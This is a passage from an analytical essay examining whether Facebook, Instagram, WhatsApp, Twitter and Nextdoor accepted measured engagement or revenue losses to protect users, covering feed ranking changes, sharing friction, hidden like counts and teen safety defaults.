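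Facebook changed the new ranking when it reduced the number of daily users. In April 2018, three months after the announcement, staff found that relying on MSI was "hurting" the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They wrote that Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, within nine months of the announcement, Facebook had made its first exception, choosing 11 countries for what it called a "more balanced strategy" with "appropriate amounts of video". In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, but that ranking public content better would. Facebook continued to use the metric.

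Zuckerberg still cited the change as proof of good faith in 2021. In a letter reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg breaks silence, denies Facebook whistleblower's claims* (2021), he wrote that Facebook had shown fewer viral videos even though it knew people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company focused on profits over people would do that. His argument is fair for the cuts of late 2017 but weak for the MSI ranking, because a company that cared only about profit would also have tried to keep its users posting and commenting. The MSI ranking counts as an expected loss only if the loss is measured in time spent.

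### What the score rewarded

The score had worse effects than a few lost minutes. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that his most divisive articles were doing best. One, a list of things that "almost all white people" were supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an obvious interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the claim in November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The pattern also held when the analysis included 13 other popular publishers and sites.

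Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for a shift in its posts, which it estimated had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain described themselves as trapped in negative campaigning. These reports are weaker evidence than the click data, because politicians have good reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The ranking did achieve some of what Facebook had promised, since posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

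Facebook rejects the charge that the ranking divided people. Its director of policy communications, Lena Pietsch, replied in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"* that the goal was to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed. But Facebook's researchers had made a narrower finding, that publishers and parties were changing what they posted, which can be true even if Facebook contributed little to national polarisation. Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook pushed anger for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers do not want to appear next to angry content. The leaked documents show that the company took a long time to correct a score that promoted anger by accident, though nothing in them suggests that anybody set out to promote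 it.

The angry emoji is the best-documented example. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that it counted for five points in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed reducing the reaction's weight or removing it entirely, but managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. A colleague later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points in 2020 and set the angry one to zero that September.

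Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their level of activity did not change. This was not very surprising, because people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions produced about 2 billion points, against 63 billion from likes. Facebook had spent more than a year debating this protective change. According to Metz, the staff who proposed the last step asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

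The scoring system also weakened Facebook's other protections. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook might halve the score of a post it judged harmful, which would push an average post far down the feed but leave the highest-scoring posts at the top.

### The reshare chain

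A more consequential proposal concerned reshares. If one person shares a post, a friend shares it again and a stranger shares it from there, the post soon reaches people with no connection to whoever wrote it. The ranking encouraged these chains through a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's position if Facebook predicted that people further down the chain would comment on it or share it. Viewers might see a post near the top of their feed even if it didn't interest them, because their friends' friends were likely to argue about it.

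In early tests, reducing this term for political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg extending the change to other content. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April. She said Zuckerberg was open to a test but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

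Facebook's own staff pointed out that limiting the change to political and health posts was flawed in practice, because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them in the countries where Facebook most feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test, proposed dropping the term for every kind of post in most of these countries. The test would compare this with slowing posts that were spreading quickly and with demoting posts at least two reshares deep. It would cover 4% of users, a quarter of them as a control group, and exclude the United States. The team planned to judge the measures by their effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as on MSI and sessions.

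In 2018 Zuckerberg had said that Facebook would give up time spent on the platform for meaningful interactions. By 2020 MSI had itself become an engagement metric, and a protective change had to leave it intact. Zuckerberg refused the proposal, at least in its wider version. No figure for the expected loss is public, so it is impossible to say what he considered "material". Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimisation can be exploited and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems, the same kind of team that had made the proposal.

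### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In a test later in 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*). Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and moved those posts down in the feed.

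The first version reduced the objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. A summary on the company's internal network read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". So the team tried a version that demoted more posts but moved each one down less. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

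The company was therefore willing to protect users up to the point where it could measure a loss. Neither the size of the fall in sessions nor the length of the test is public, and a short test can overstate or understate a lasting loss. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed decision solely because of time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over such decisions. In its own summary, the team gave only one reason for trying something else, the fall in sessions. Other considerations may also have counted, so the first part of Osborne's reply could still be true of this case.

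Launching the strong version would have been a sacrifice, because Facebook had measured a loss and was free to accept it, and users themselves had said what they considered harmful. Facebook instead launched a version that was an ordinary improvement to the product.

Protective changes also faced obstacles other than lost engagement that year. Roose and colleagues report that Facebook's policy staff vetoed a tool that would have told people when they had interacted with false news, because they feared it would mostly notify people who shared stories from right-wing sites. The staff also limited a system for demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke floods of hateful comments, to Facebook groups. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the teams that clean up the platform, disputed this, saying that the notification tool had not worked well enough and that the other system could punish publishers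 for what their followers wrote. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, quotes the company's denial that it withheld feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and argues that internal documents contradict it. If so, Facebook refused some changes for political reasons, even though the refusals look like decisions about growth.

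### The election measures

Facebook had also prepared emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" plans, for a contested presidential election. Several days after the vote of 3 November 2020, with false stories about discarded ballots spreading quickly, employees asked Zuckerberg to use one of these plans. He agreed to give more weight to Facebook's secret score for each news publisher's quality, which normally had a minor part in the ranking. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so.

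Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", and in December Facebook returned the score to its usual weight. Osborne told Input that the earlier weighting was a temporary change to limit false claims about the election, and that Facebook still made sure people saw authoritative news.

Haugen accused Facebook of relaxing its safeguards too early, before the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Pietsch replied that the company had adjusted its measures as signals from the platform and law enforcement changed, that "the measures we did need" had stayed until February, and that some were still in force, such as the one against recommending new political groups. But Merrill and Oremus reported that right after the riot Facebook rushed to restore measures it had undone. One of them capped the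 extra weight given to live video at 60 times, instead of as much as 600. Facebook did not answer their questions about it. Restoring the cap suggests that Facebook had misjudged the risk of removing it, but not that the removal caused the riot.

On the available evidence, the boost for news quality doesn't count as a sacrifice. It was meant to limit false claims in an emergency, it lasted about a month, and employees who wanted to keep it did not know how it would affect time spent on Facebook. Its benefits were also modest. A later study of web browsing by 1.3 million US desktop users found fewer daily visits to low-quality publishers but little effect on their traffic from month to month (cited in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025).

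### The return of video

Facebook's retreat from passive video ended when TikTok became a serious rival. TikTok picks short videos for each viewer with little regard to whom the viewer knows, nearly the opposite of what Facebook had announced in 2018. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, responded with its own short videos, Reels, first on Instagram and then on Facebook.

In February 2022 Facebook reported its first worldwide fall in daily users, and the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). Zuckerberg told investors that July that about 15% of the posts in a person's Facebook feed came from accounts they did not follow, and that he expected the share to more than double by the end of 2023. He also said that Reels earned less than the rest of the feed, so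 its growth would hold back revenue for a while. Facebook had given up little revenue by cutting back passive video in 2018 because such video earned little, but in 2022 Meta accepted those low earnings to win people's time back from TikTok.

By 2025 friends' posts took up only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook, according to the ruling in a competition case, FTC v. Meta. Meta credited better recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent in the third quarter of that year, the same proportion that Zuckerberg had announced giving up in 2017. The baselines differ, but the comparison is a fair measure of how completely Facebook's goal had changed.

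Meta could argue that people's tastes had changed and that a feed of friends' posts would not have kept them on Facebook. That may be right, since personal posting began to decline before TikTok and the 2018 ranking change only slowed the decline. It is harder to argue from the company's own research that the turn to Reels was good for users. If Ginsberg and Burke were right, watching strangers' videos without talking to anyone is the kind of use that does people least good.

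### Less politics, then more

In the same years Facebook reduced political posts, which drew a lot of comments. In February 2021 it began to test a feed with less politics on a small share of users in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, using a model that predicted whether a post was political. At the end of August, after what it called "positive results" in user surveys, it extended the test to Ireland, Sweden, Spain and Costa Rica. According to CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021), it would also give less weight to predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts, and more to the chance that a viewer would react badly. This was part of a change that Zuckerberg had declined to make for all content sixteen months earlier. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to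 outweigh the benefits.

Facebook said it made the change because users wanted less politics. It also had a political motive, since critics blamed it for helping protesters dispute the election and organise before 6 January. The potential loss was small, because politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw in their feeds, according to the company, and 8% of the 1,730 posts that Nieman Lab collected from users' feeds. Facebook announced no loss of time or users from the change, so there is no evidence that it expected one.

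Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news outlets from January 2016 to February 2025, which had received 7.9 billion reactions, and compared them with posts by 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Between 2021 and 2024, the average number of reactions to a news post fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by about the same percentage. The outlets had not posted less, Facebook had not lost users, and other social networks showed no similar fall, so Facebook's ranking of posts is by far the most likely explanation. Outlets with poor ratings for accuracy lost the most.

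The comparison probably overstates the effect a little. When Facebook shows less news it has to show something else, so the same change may have caused some of the rise for Walmart and the NFL. Reactions are also an indirect measure of how many people saw a post, though Talaga and colleagues checked them against view counts. And the decline covers several decisions with different motives, including two that weren't made for users' welfare. Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 in a dispute over a law that would have made it pay publishers, and it closed its separate news tab in 2024.

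Meta ended the policy in January 2025, two months after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and relaxed its moderation rules at the same time. Zuckerberg explained the change by saying that users had once asked for less politics because it was stressful but had now begun to ask for it again. Reactions to news recovered, most of all for the low-quality outlets. The size of the lasting effect is uncertain because Talaga and colleagues' data end on 13 February, only weeks after the announcement, and the recovery had started around the election, when interest in news is high anyway.

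The reduction in politics lasted almost four years, much longer than the restraint on video in India. Users may well have been better off for it, but it doesn't count as a sacrifice because Facebook never showed that it expected to lose engagement. No rival forced Meta to end it. Meta cited users' wishes both when it started the policy and when it ended it, and both changes were also politically convenient at the time.

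## Making sharing slower and hiding like counts

Facebook's feed changes altered what people saw. A platform can also make posts slower to share or hide how popular they are. Nextdoor added a form to reports of crime in 2016, WhatsApp began to limit forwarding in 2018, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes in 2019, and Twitter put an extra step before retweets in 2020. All four companies measured a loss, but the size of the loss was a poor predictor of how long each change lasted.

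### What a few seconds can do

Friction is an added step or limit that makes an action, such as forwarding a message, slower or rarer. A small step can prevent a lot of sharing because people pass on many things that they barely care about. Suppose the value people place on a share, measured in the seconds of effort they would spend on it, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 9 seconds. A new step that takes 2 seconds then stops

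1 − e^(−2/9) ≈ 20%

of all shares, starting with the ones people valued least.

The effect is larger when messages travel in chains. If each copy of a message leads to 0.9 further copies on average, one original produces 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies, counting itself. If that average falls to 0.8, the total falls to 5 copies. Both examples use invented numbers, but they show why a limit that seems trivial to one user can have a large effect across the platform.

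A test can show within days how much sharing falls, but not whether the shares it prevented were false or hurtful. Guriev and Henry estimated that measures against false news work mainly by making sharing take more effort and by reminding people that their reputation is at stake, and that changing beliefs about what is true matters little, even with fact-checking. If that is right, friction alone will also stop a good deal of harmless sharing.

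### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Before July 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to as many as 256 people, with no label to show them it was a forward, according to MIT Technology Review. That year, rumours about child abductors spread through the app in India and mobs lynched people. Fortune (2018) reported that the Indian government warned WhatsApp that it might sue, and that the company announced a test of forwarding limits the same day. The limit was 20 chats at once, or five in India, where WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos.

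The test ran for six months and "significantly reduced" forwarding, according to a January 2019 update to WhatsApp's original announcement (WhatsApp, 2018). The company then applied the limit of five to everyone, to keep the service focused on private messages between close contacts. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it added a stricter rule that people could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. When it announced this rule, WhatsApp said its earlier limits had cut forwards worldwide by 25%. About two weeks later, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

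Both figures come from the company, which did not explain how it calculated them. The 70% figure is probably the less reliable of the two. WhatsApp had just seen a large rise in forwarding because of the pandemic, so the fall began from an unusually high level. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues studied about 10 million messages in Brazil and found that the limits were easy to get round and that many copies of viral messages lacked the "forwarded many times" label. A count of labelled messages would miss those copies.

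WhatsApp reported that forwarding fell but published no other measure of the benefit. It cannot read its users' messages, because they are encrypted from sender to recipient, so it could not count false messages or demote them as Facebook does. Limiting all forwarding, including of jokes and prayers, was one of the few tools it had.

WhatsApp also had little to lose from the limit. It showed no ads in people's chats, so it lost no advertising space when somebody didn't forward a video. People mainly used it to talk to existing contacts, which the limit didn't prevent. The company reported no figures for time spent or daily users, so there is no evidence that it gave up anything except forwards.

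The Indian limit is hard to classify as a sacrifice because WhatsApp set it under threat of legal action. The worldwide limit of five is a better candidate because WhatsApp extended it far beyond India, knowing from its test that forwarding would fall. WhatsApp also kept tightening the rules. In 2022, WABetaInfo reported a restriction that let users send an already forwarded message to only one group chat at a time.

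### Twitter's retweet prompt

From 20 October 2020, pressing Twitter's retweet button opened the screen for writing a quote tweet, which is a retweet with a comment added. People could leave the comment empty to post an ordinary retweet, so retweeting took about one extra tap. The US presidential election was two weeks away, and Twitter hoped that people would think about why they were spreading a post. It admitted that the change added "some extra friction", in an announcement quoted in the GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution Jan 2012* (2021).

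In mid-November Twitter (2020) reported that retweets had fallen by 23%, quote tweets had risen by 26%, and the two combined had fallen by 20%. These percentages are consistent only if quote tweets had made up about 6% of all shares. So for every 100 earlier shares, Twitter lost about 22 retweets and gained fewer than two quote tweets. It later found that 45% of the additional quote tweets were a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter therefore gained roughly one quote tweet of at least 25 characters for every 40 shares it lost.

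An outside count suggests an even larger fall. Using a 1% sample of tweets, the GDELT Project found that daily tweets dropped from about 500 million to 400 million and that the share that were retweets dropped from 50% to 40%. This implies that retweets fell by about 36%, from 250 million a day to 160 million. The estimate is rough because the figures are round, and Twitter's changes to recommendations and trending topics at the same time may have contributed to the fall. But Twitter withdrew those changes in November, and the number of tweets began to recover only after the retweet prompt ended in December.

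The prompt reduced news sharing in general, not just the sharing of bad information. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that people shared less news and visited the outlets' websites less. Morales reported in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) that retweets of news outlets fell by more than 15% on average, and that outlets where misinformation was more common lost no more than the others. Liberal outlets lost over 20% and conservative ones 5%, because conservative users changed their behaviour less. Similarly, in the simulations in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their quality. Quality improved when friction was combined with a way for users to learn.

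Twitter changed its view of the 20% fall in sharing within about a month. In November it wrote that the prompt had slowed misleading information "by virtue of an overall reduction in the amount of sharing", and kept the prompt in place. On 16 December it restored the normal button, mainly because, it said, people had not added thoughtful comments. In a thread quoted by 9to5Mac, it also listed the fall in sharing as a reason. The complaint about comments was fair, but it did not cancel the benefit Twitter had described in November. The election was also over by then, which removed much of the reason for slowing sharing.

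In another of the October changes, which ended even sooner, Twitter stopped recommending tweets merely because someone the user followed had liked them. It called the slower spread of such tweets "a worthwhile sacrifice". About three weeks later it brought the recommendations back, because it had found no significant effect on misinformation and people were discovering fewer conversations and accounts.

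The prompt lasted eight weeks. Twitter chose it freely and predicted some friction, but published no forecast of how much sharing it would lose and no figures for revenue or daily users. It made a brief sacrifice by keeping the prompt for another month after measuring the loss. It ended the prompt almost two years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the change of owner does not explain the decision.

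### Nextdoor's form

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, made it harder to publish some of its liveliest posts. By 2015 some members were using its Crime and Safety section to report black men for driving cars or Hispanic women for knocking on doors. The company designed a form that asked members whether what they had seen was suspicious apart from the person's race. If members mentioned race, they also had to give other details, such as clothing or hair, or the software would block the post. Some engineers wanted the software only to suggest a better description, according to MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016).

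Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* describes how Nextdoor tested six versions of the form from April 2016 and kept a control group on the old one. Reviewers from inside and outside the company rated posts that mentioned race on a four-point scale, from "not profiling" to "definitely" profiling, without knowing which version the writer had used. With the best version, posts containing racial profiling fell by 75%. MPR News had reported a fall of about 50% at an earlier stage.

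Blind rating cannot fix one weakness in this result. Nextdoor's definition of racial profiling included descriptions that gave a suspect's race and too little else, so a form that requires more detail will reduce such posts almost automatically, even if the writers are as suspicious of their neighbours as before. The extra detail still has some value, since an innocent person is less likely to match a description that includes a detail such as red shoelaces.

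The cost is easy to misread. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Rolls Out Product Fix It Hopes Will Stem Racial Profiling* reported that the number of crime and safety reports abandoned before publication rose by 50%, which does not mean that half of the users gave up. If people had previously abandoned a share *a* of the reports they started, the number published would fall by

0.5*a*/(1 − *a*).

That is about 6% if they used to abandon one report in ten, and 33% if they used to abandon four in ten. Nextdoor did not publish the original abandonment rate. Nirav Tolia, its chief executive, called the drop-off "fairly significant" and said that the form had a "business cost". A later University of Michigan School of Information study helps explain that cost. Posts about suspicious people or activity made up only about 6% of the posts in its sample, but they drew the most comments on average.

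Nextdoor also had a lot to lose by doing nothing. Neighbors for Racial Justice, a group in Oakland, California, had proposed much of the design, and the city's vice mayor had encouraged departments to stop using the site until the company acted. Nextdoor relied on partnerships with more than 1,600 public agencies to attract members. Tolia said the company felt "morally obligated" to act. That may be true, but a boycott by city governments could have hurt it more than some abandoned posts.

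In August 2016 Nextdoor (2016) announced that the form was live in all 110,000 of its US neighbourhoods, but this was true only of the website. Nine months later BuzzFeed News found that the form had just reached Android phones and was still missing from iPhones. It also found that the form didn't cover comments or urgent alerts. The 75% fall therefore applies to the posts Nextdoor tested, and the fall across the whole service was probably smaller. Complaints about profiling continued, and in 2020 the company dropped a feature for forwarding posts to the police, as Gizmodo's *Nextdoor Drops ‘Forward to Police’ Feature After Rampant Concerns of Racial Profiling* reported.

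Still, the form survived a change of chief executive. In October 2021, Tolia's successor, Sarah Friar, described it as part of the product and put the reduction in profiling at almost 70% (Hetzner, 2021, *Social media’s growth-at-all-costs mentality is damaging communities, says CEO of Nextdoor*). She also described a newer prompt that asks people to reconsider an unkind reply before posting it. Over a third rewrote their reply, and Friar acknowledged that this could reduce engagement. The prompt was still in use in 2025, according to Nextdoor's (2026) announcement of that year's transparency report.

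### Project Daisy

Instagram's plan to hide like counts, known inside the company as Project Daisy, has the most detailed public record of the four cases. That record comes from documents that Frances Haugen disclosed, which Harvard researchers analysed in a draft paper, *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. In the tested version, people could see like counts on their own posts but not on other people's. The company hoped to relieve teenagers who worried about their like counts, signal that it "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation.

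Instagram gave this version to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks, from 14 November to 25 December 2019. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The number of ads people saw barely changed, but they clicked on 0.9% fewer in the last two weeks of the test, so the drop in clicks probably caused the loss. Use of the app fell slightly.

| Metric | All users | Teenagers |
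| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily users | −0.09% (±0.07) | +0.02% (±0.16) |
| Sessions | −0.28% (±0.21) | −0.34% (±0.40) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (±0.24) | −0.19% (±0.49) |
| Likes given | −1.16% (±0.32) | −1.04% (±0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (±0.70) | −2.67% (±1.03) |

Teenagers' visits and time spent did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but the margins of error for teenagers are about twice as wide, so their use may well have fallen as much as everyone else's.

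The evidence that Project Daisy improved teenagers' well-being is weaker than the draft paper's summary suggests. Instagram asked about 5,500 younger users how good they had felt while looking at their feed. After seven weeks, the scores were almost the same, at 3.51 with likes hidden and 3.52 with likes visible. Those with likes hidden also found their time on the app no more meaningful. Older users felt slightly worse after three weeks, but the difference had gone by week seven.

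The clearest improvements concerned likes themselves. Younger users in the test compared their like counts with other people's less often (2.44 against 2.64) and cared a little less about how many they received. They were also more likely to say that hiding the counts would make Instagram better for them and for others. Their favourable opinion of the feature has some value, but it doesn't measure how they felt. A separate survey of about 100,000 people in 2020 linked the change to a 2% reduction in negative social comparison, meaning how often people felt worse about themselves after seeing others' posts.

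Users also lost something, because they found it harder to see which posts were popular. One participant said a meme they would otherwise scroll past might be worth reading if it had a hundred thousand likes. So even a manager who cared only about users' welfare could have hesitated over Daisy.

Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended a launch, partly because of the "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics", but called it "a judgment call". They advised against launching on Facebook, where a smaller test in Australia had shown fewer sessions, posts and comments. Adults there worried little about likes. Teenagers had responded much as they had on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and the Harvard researchers argue that the company gave them too little weight.

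Instagram planned to launch the change on 3 March 2020 but did not. In a later internal document, staff considered either launching Daisy with more research and adjustments, or blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released it in May 2021 as a setting that was off by default. It said that hiding the counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". This fits the survey results, and giving people a choice has merit. But the default also protected revenue, since most people never change a setting. Hiding the counts from teenagers became mandatory only in 2026.

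Hiding like counts for everyone would have been a sacrifice, because Instagram had measured the loss, nobody was forcing it to act, and young users could have switched to other apps. Instagram gave up very little by making the change optional. It's unclear from the public record whether revenue was the deciding factor, but the staff's second option shows that missing a revenue target was a possible reason to stop the launch.

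### Why WhatsApp's limit lasted longer than Twitter's prompt

WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits for years, while Twitter gave up on slowing sharing after eight weeks. The size of the loss cannot explain the difference, since WhatsApp lost 25% of its forwards and Twitter lost 20% of its shares. It is more likely that shares were worth more to Twitter. Retweets filled people's timelines, where Twitter sold its ads, and brought new audiences to the accounts they followed. WhatsApp earned nothing from forwards, and having fewer of them made it more like the private messenger the company wanted.

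The companies also had different aims. WhatsApp wanted to slow messages down, and a fall in forwarding did that directly. Twitter wanted better comments but got one-word ones, which gave it a defensible reason to stop. The outside pressure on Twitter was also tied to an election with a fixed date, whereas rumours on WhatsApp returned with the pandemic. Nextdoor needed the trust of cities and police departments for as long as it wanted them as partners, which may explain why it kept its form after the bad publicity of 2015 had passed.

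Project Daisy fits the idea that revenue matters more to platforms than use. Facebook accepted a 5% loss of time in 2017, when it cut viral videos that earned little. Hiding like counts reduced time on Instagram by only about a seventeenth as much, but it also reduced revenue by 1%, and the company made the change optional. Facebook's version of the project fits less well, because the company dropped it without finding a significant loss of revenue. But that estimate, from a test in Australia, had a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the test could easily have missed a loss as large as Instagram's.

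## Protective defaults for teenagers: measured, delayed, then adopted

When Instagram released hidden like counts as an optional setting in 2021, only 0.72% of users turned it on. The figure comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for six school districts filed in their case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. Instagram also had to decide whether several other protections for teenagers should be defaults or options. Its staff argued for years about whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that only approved followers could see their posts. A Meta researcher recommended this in 2019, and Instagram made the change for all teenagers five years later.

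### Optional tools that few people used

In 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling. In 2023, it launched Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night. Jurors saw internal documents on how many people used these tools in August 2026, at a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reported adoption rates of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode. The school districts' lawyers give lower figures, 0.45% and 0.26%, perhaps because their figures cover a different group of users or a different period.

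Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018, wrote when Take a Break came out that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Retention can be that high even when hardly anybody uses the tool. If 1.8% of teenagers set a reminder and nine in ten of them keep it, about 1.6% of teenagers have one. Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption, but said use had "significantly improved" since then. Take a Break has been on by default for teenagers since 2024, according to *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026).

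Optional tools fail mainly because people don't know about them. Meta's research in 2019 found that its tools were hard to find, and a former head of safety at Instagram testified that most users leave their settings alone until they are in a crisis. For the same reason, the company loses very little engagement by offering optional tools. If a tool cut the time of everyone who had it by 10%, and 1.8% of teenagers had it, their total time would fall by 0.18%. Meta says 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds have stayed in its current default restrictions. If that share of teenagers had the tool, their total time would fall by 9.7%.

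The argument for leaving the choice to users is weak for a 13-year-old who has never opened the settings menu. It is otherwise reasonable, because the people who turn a tool on are probably those who want it most, so the first 1.8% may get more than 1.8% of the possible benefit. Meta's staff did not rely on this argument. They predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use Take a Break, and that the optional version would have no effect on time spent or revenue.

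George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on well-being at Instagram in 2022 and 2023, testified that his team had asked to turn Take a Break on by default for younger teenagers. Managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to engagement. They also refused to make Quiet Mode a default for younger teenagers. Meta had reason to expect that change to reduce engagement, because notifications caused much of the late-night use. Among teenagers who spent at least 25 minutes on Instagram every late night, more than a third of that time was in sessions that began within five minutes after a notification arrived.

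According to the school districts' brief, the Take a Break team could not test a default version because managers considered it a "one-way door": withdrawing a protection after launch would look bad. A protective default is therefore likely to last longer than most product changes, but this also gives companies a reason never to try one. A company can avoid this problem by making the protection optional. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram's first change under its August 2026 settlement with the states lets US teenagers opt out of its algorithm. The change helps only those who choose to use it.

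### Private accounts, from proposal to partial launch

Nearly everything known about the private-account decision comes from the school districts' lawyers. Meta says plaintiffs' lawyers have built a misleading story from "cherry-picked quotes". The lawyers' claims about Meta's motives warrant caution, but the estimates they cite come from Meta's staff.

In autumn 2019, Meta researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended making this the default for all teenagers, and letting only connected accounts tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. Meta then asked its growth team, which was responsible for increasing the number of users, how the change would affect use of Instagram. One reply began, "This will likely smash engagement," and listed daily and monthly users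 among the measures that would suffer. Meta postponed the decision.

Researchers returned to the idea in March 2020. By then the growth team had estimated that private accounts by default would reduce Instagram's monthly active teenagers by 1.5 million a year. Meta also estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Over a year, that comes to about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for each monthly user lost.

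The lawyers multiply the daily figure by 365 and describe the result, 1.9 billion, as interactions between adults and minors. But the estimate was for unwanted interactions, which could include spam or messages from classmates. There were also many serious cases. In March 2026, jurors in New Mexico saw internal emails that estimated 500,000 victims a day of "inappropriate interactions with children" on Instagram in 2020, as Dinzeo and Swift (2026) reported in *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial*.

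Meta refused the change in April 2020. Its well-being researchers then supported the decision in an internal note, arguing that tighter limits on contact would stop new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. This is a real drawback, particularly for a teenager who hopes to find an audience for music or art. But the note is weak evidence of why Meta refused, because managers had asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". In private, the researchers called the outcome "pretty much [the] worst-case scenario".

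When the proposal came up again in August, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users in five years. Meta did not launch it because, according to an internal document, "the growth impact was too high".

In 2021 Instagram adopted a narrower version. It stopped adults from messaging teenagers who did not follow them and preselected the private option on the sign-up screen for new users under 16. Teenagers who already had accounts got a notification encouraging them to switch. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) adds that in some countries the default applied up to age 18.

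One employee wrote that this version had "a terrible impact on teen engagement and retention" and no detectable benefit on the company's safety metrics. The same employee thought it was meant to look good to regulators, so that they would not stop a planned Instagram for children under 13. That is one person's opinion, but the protection clearly had gaps. In July 2021, 13% of 13- to 15-year-olds in an internal survey said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. In February 2022, staff found that half of the message requests reaching teenagers still came from adults. Among other failures, the block did not work on senders whose age Instagram could not predict.

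### Why the forecasts look so different

The growth team's forecasts differ less than they seem to. "Smash engagement" was a first reaction in a message, with no number attached. The 1.5 million are people who would otherwise have opened Instagram at least once a month, while the 2.2% is a share of the teenagers who use it daily.

To convert one figure into the other, an outsider would need to know how many teenagers use Instagram and whether the losses accumulate from year to year. If Instagram has 1.5 million fewer teenage users at any one time, that would be 2.2% of 68 million. If it loses another 1.5 million every year for five years, the total of 7.5 million would be 2.2% of about 340 million. Both calculations ignore the difference between daily and monthly users.

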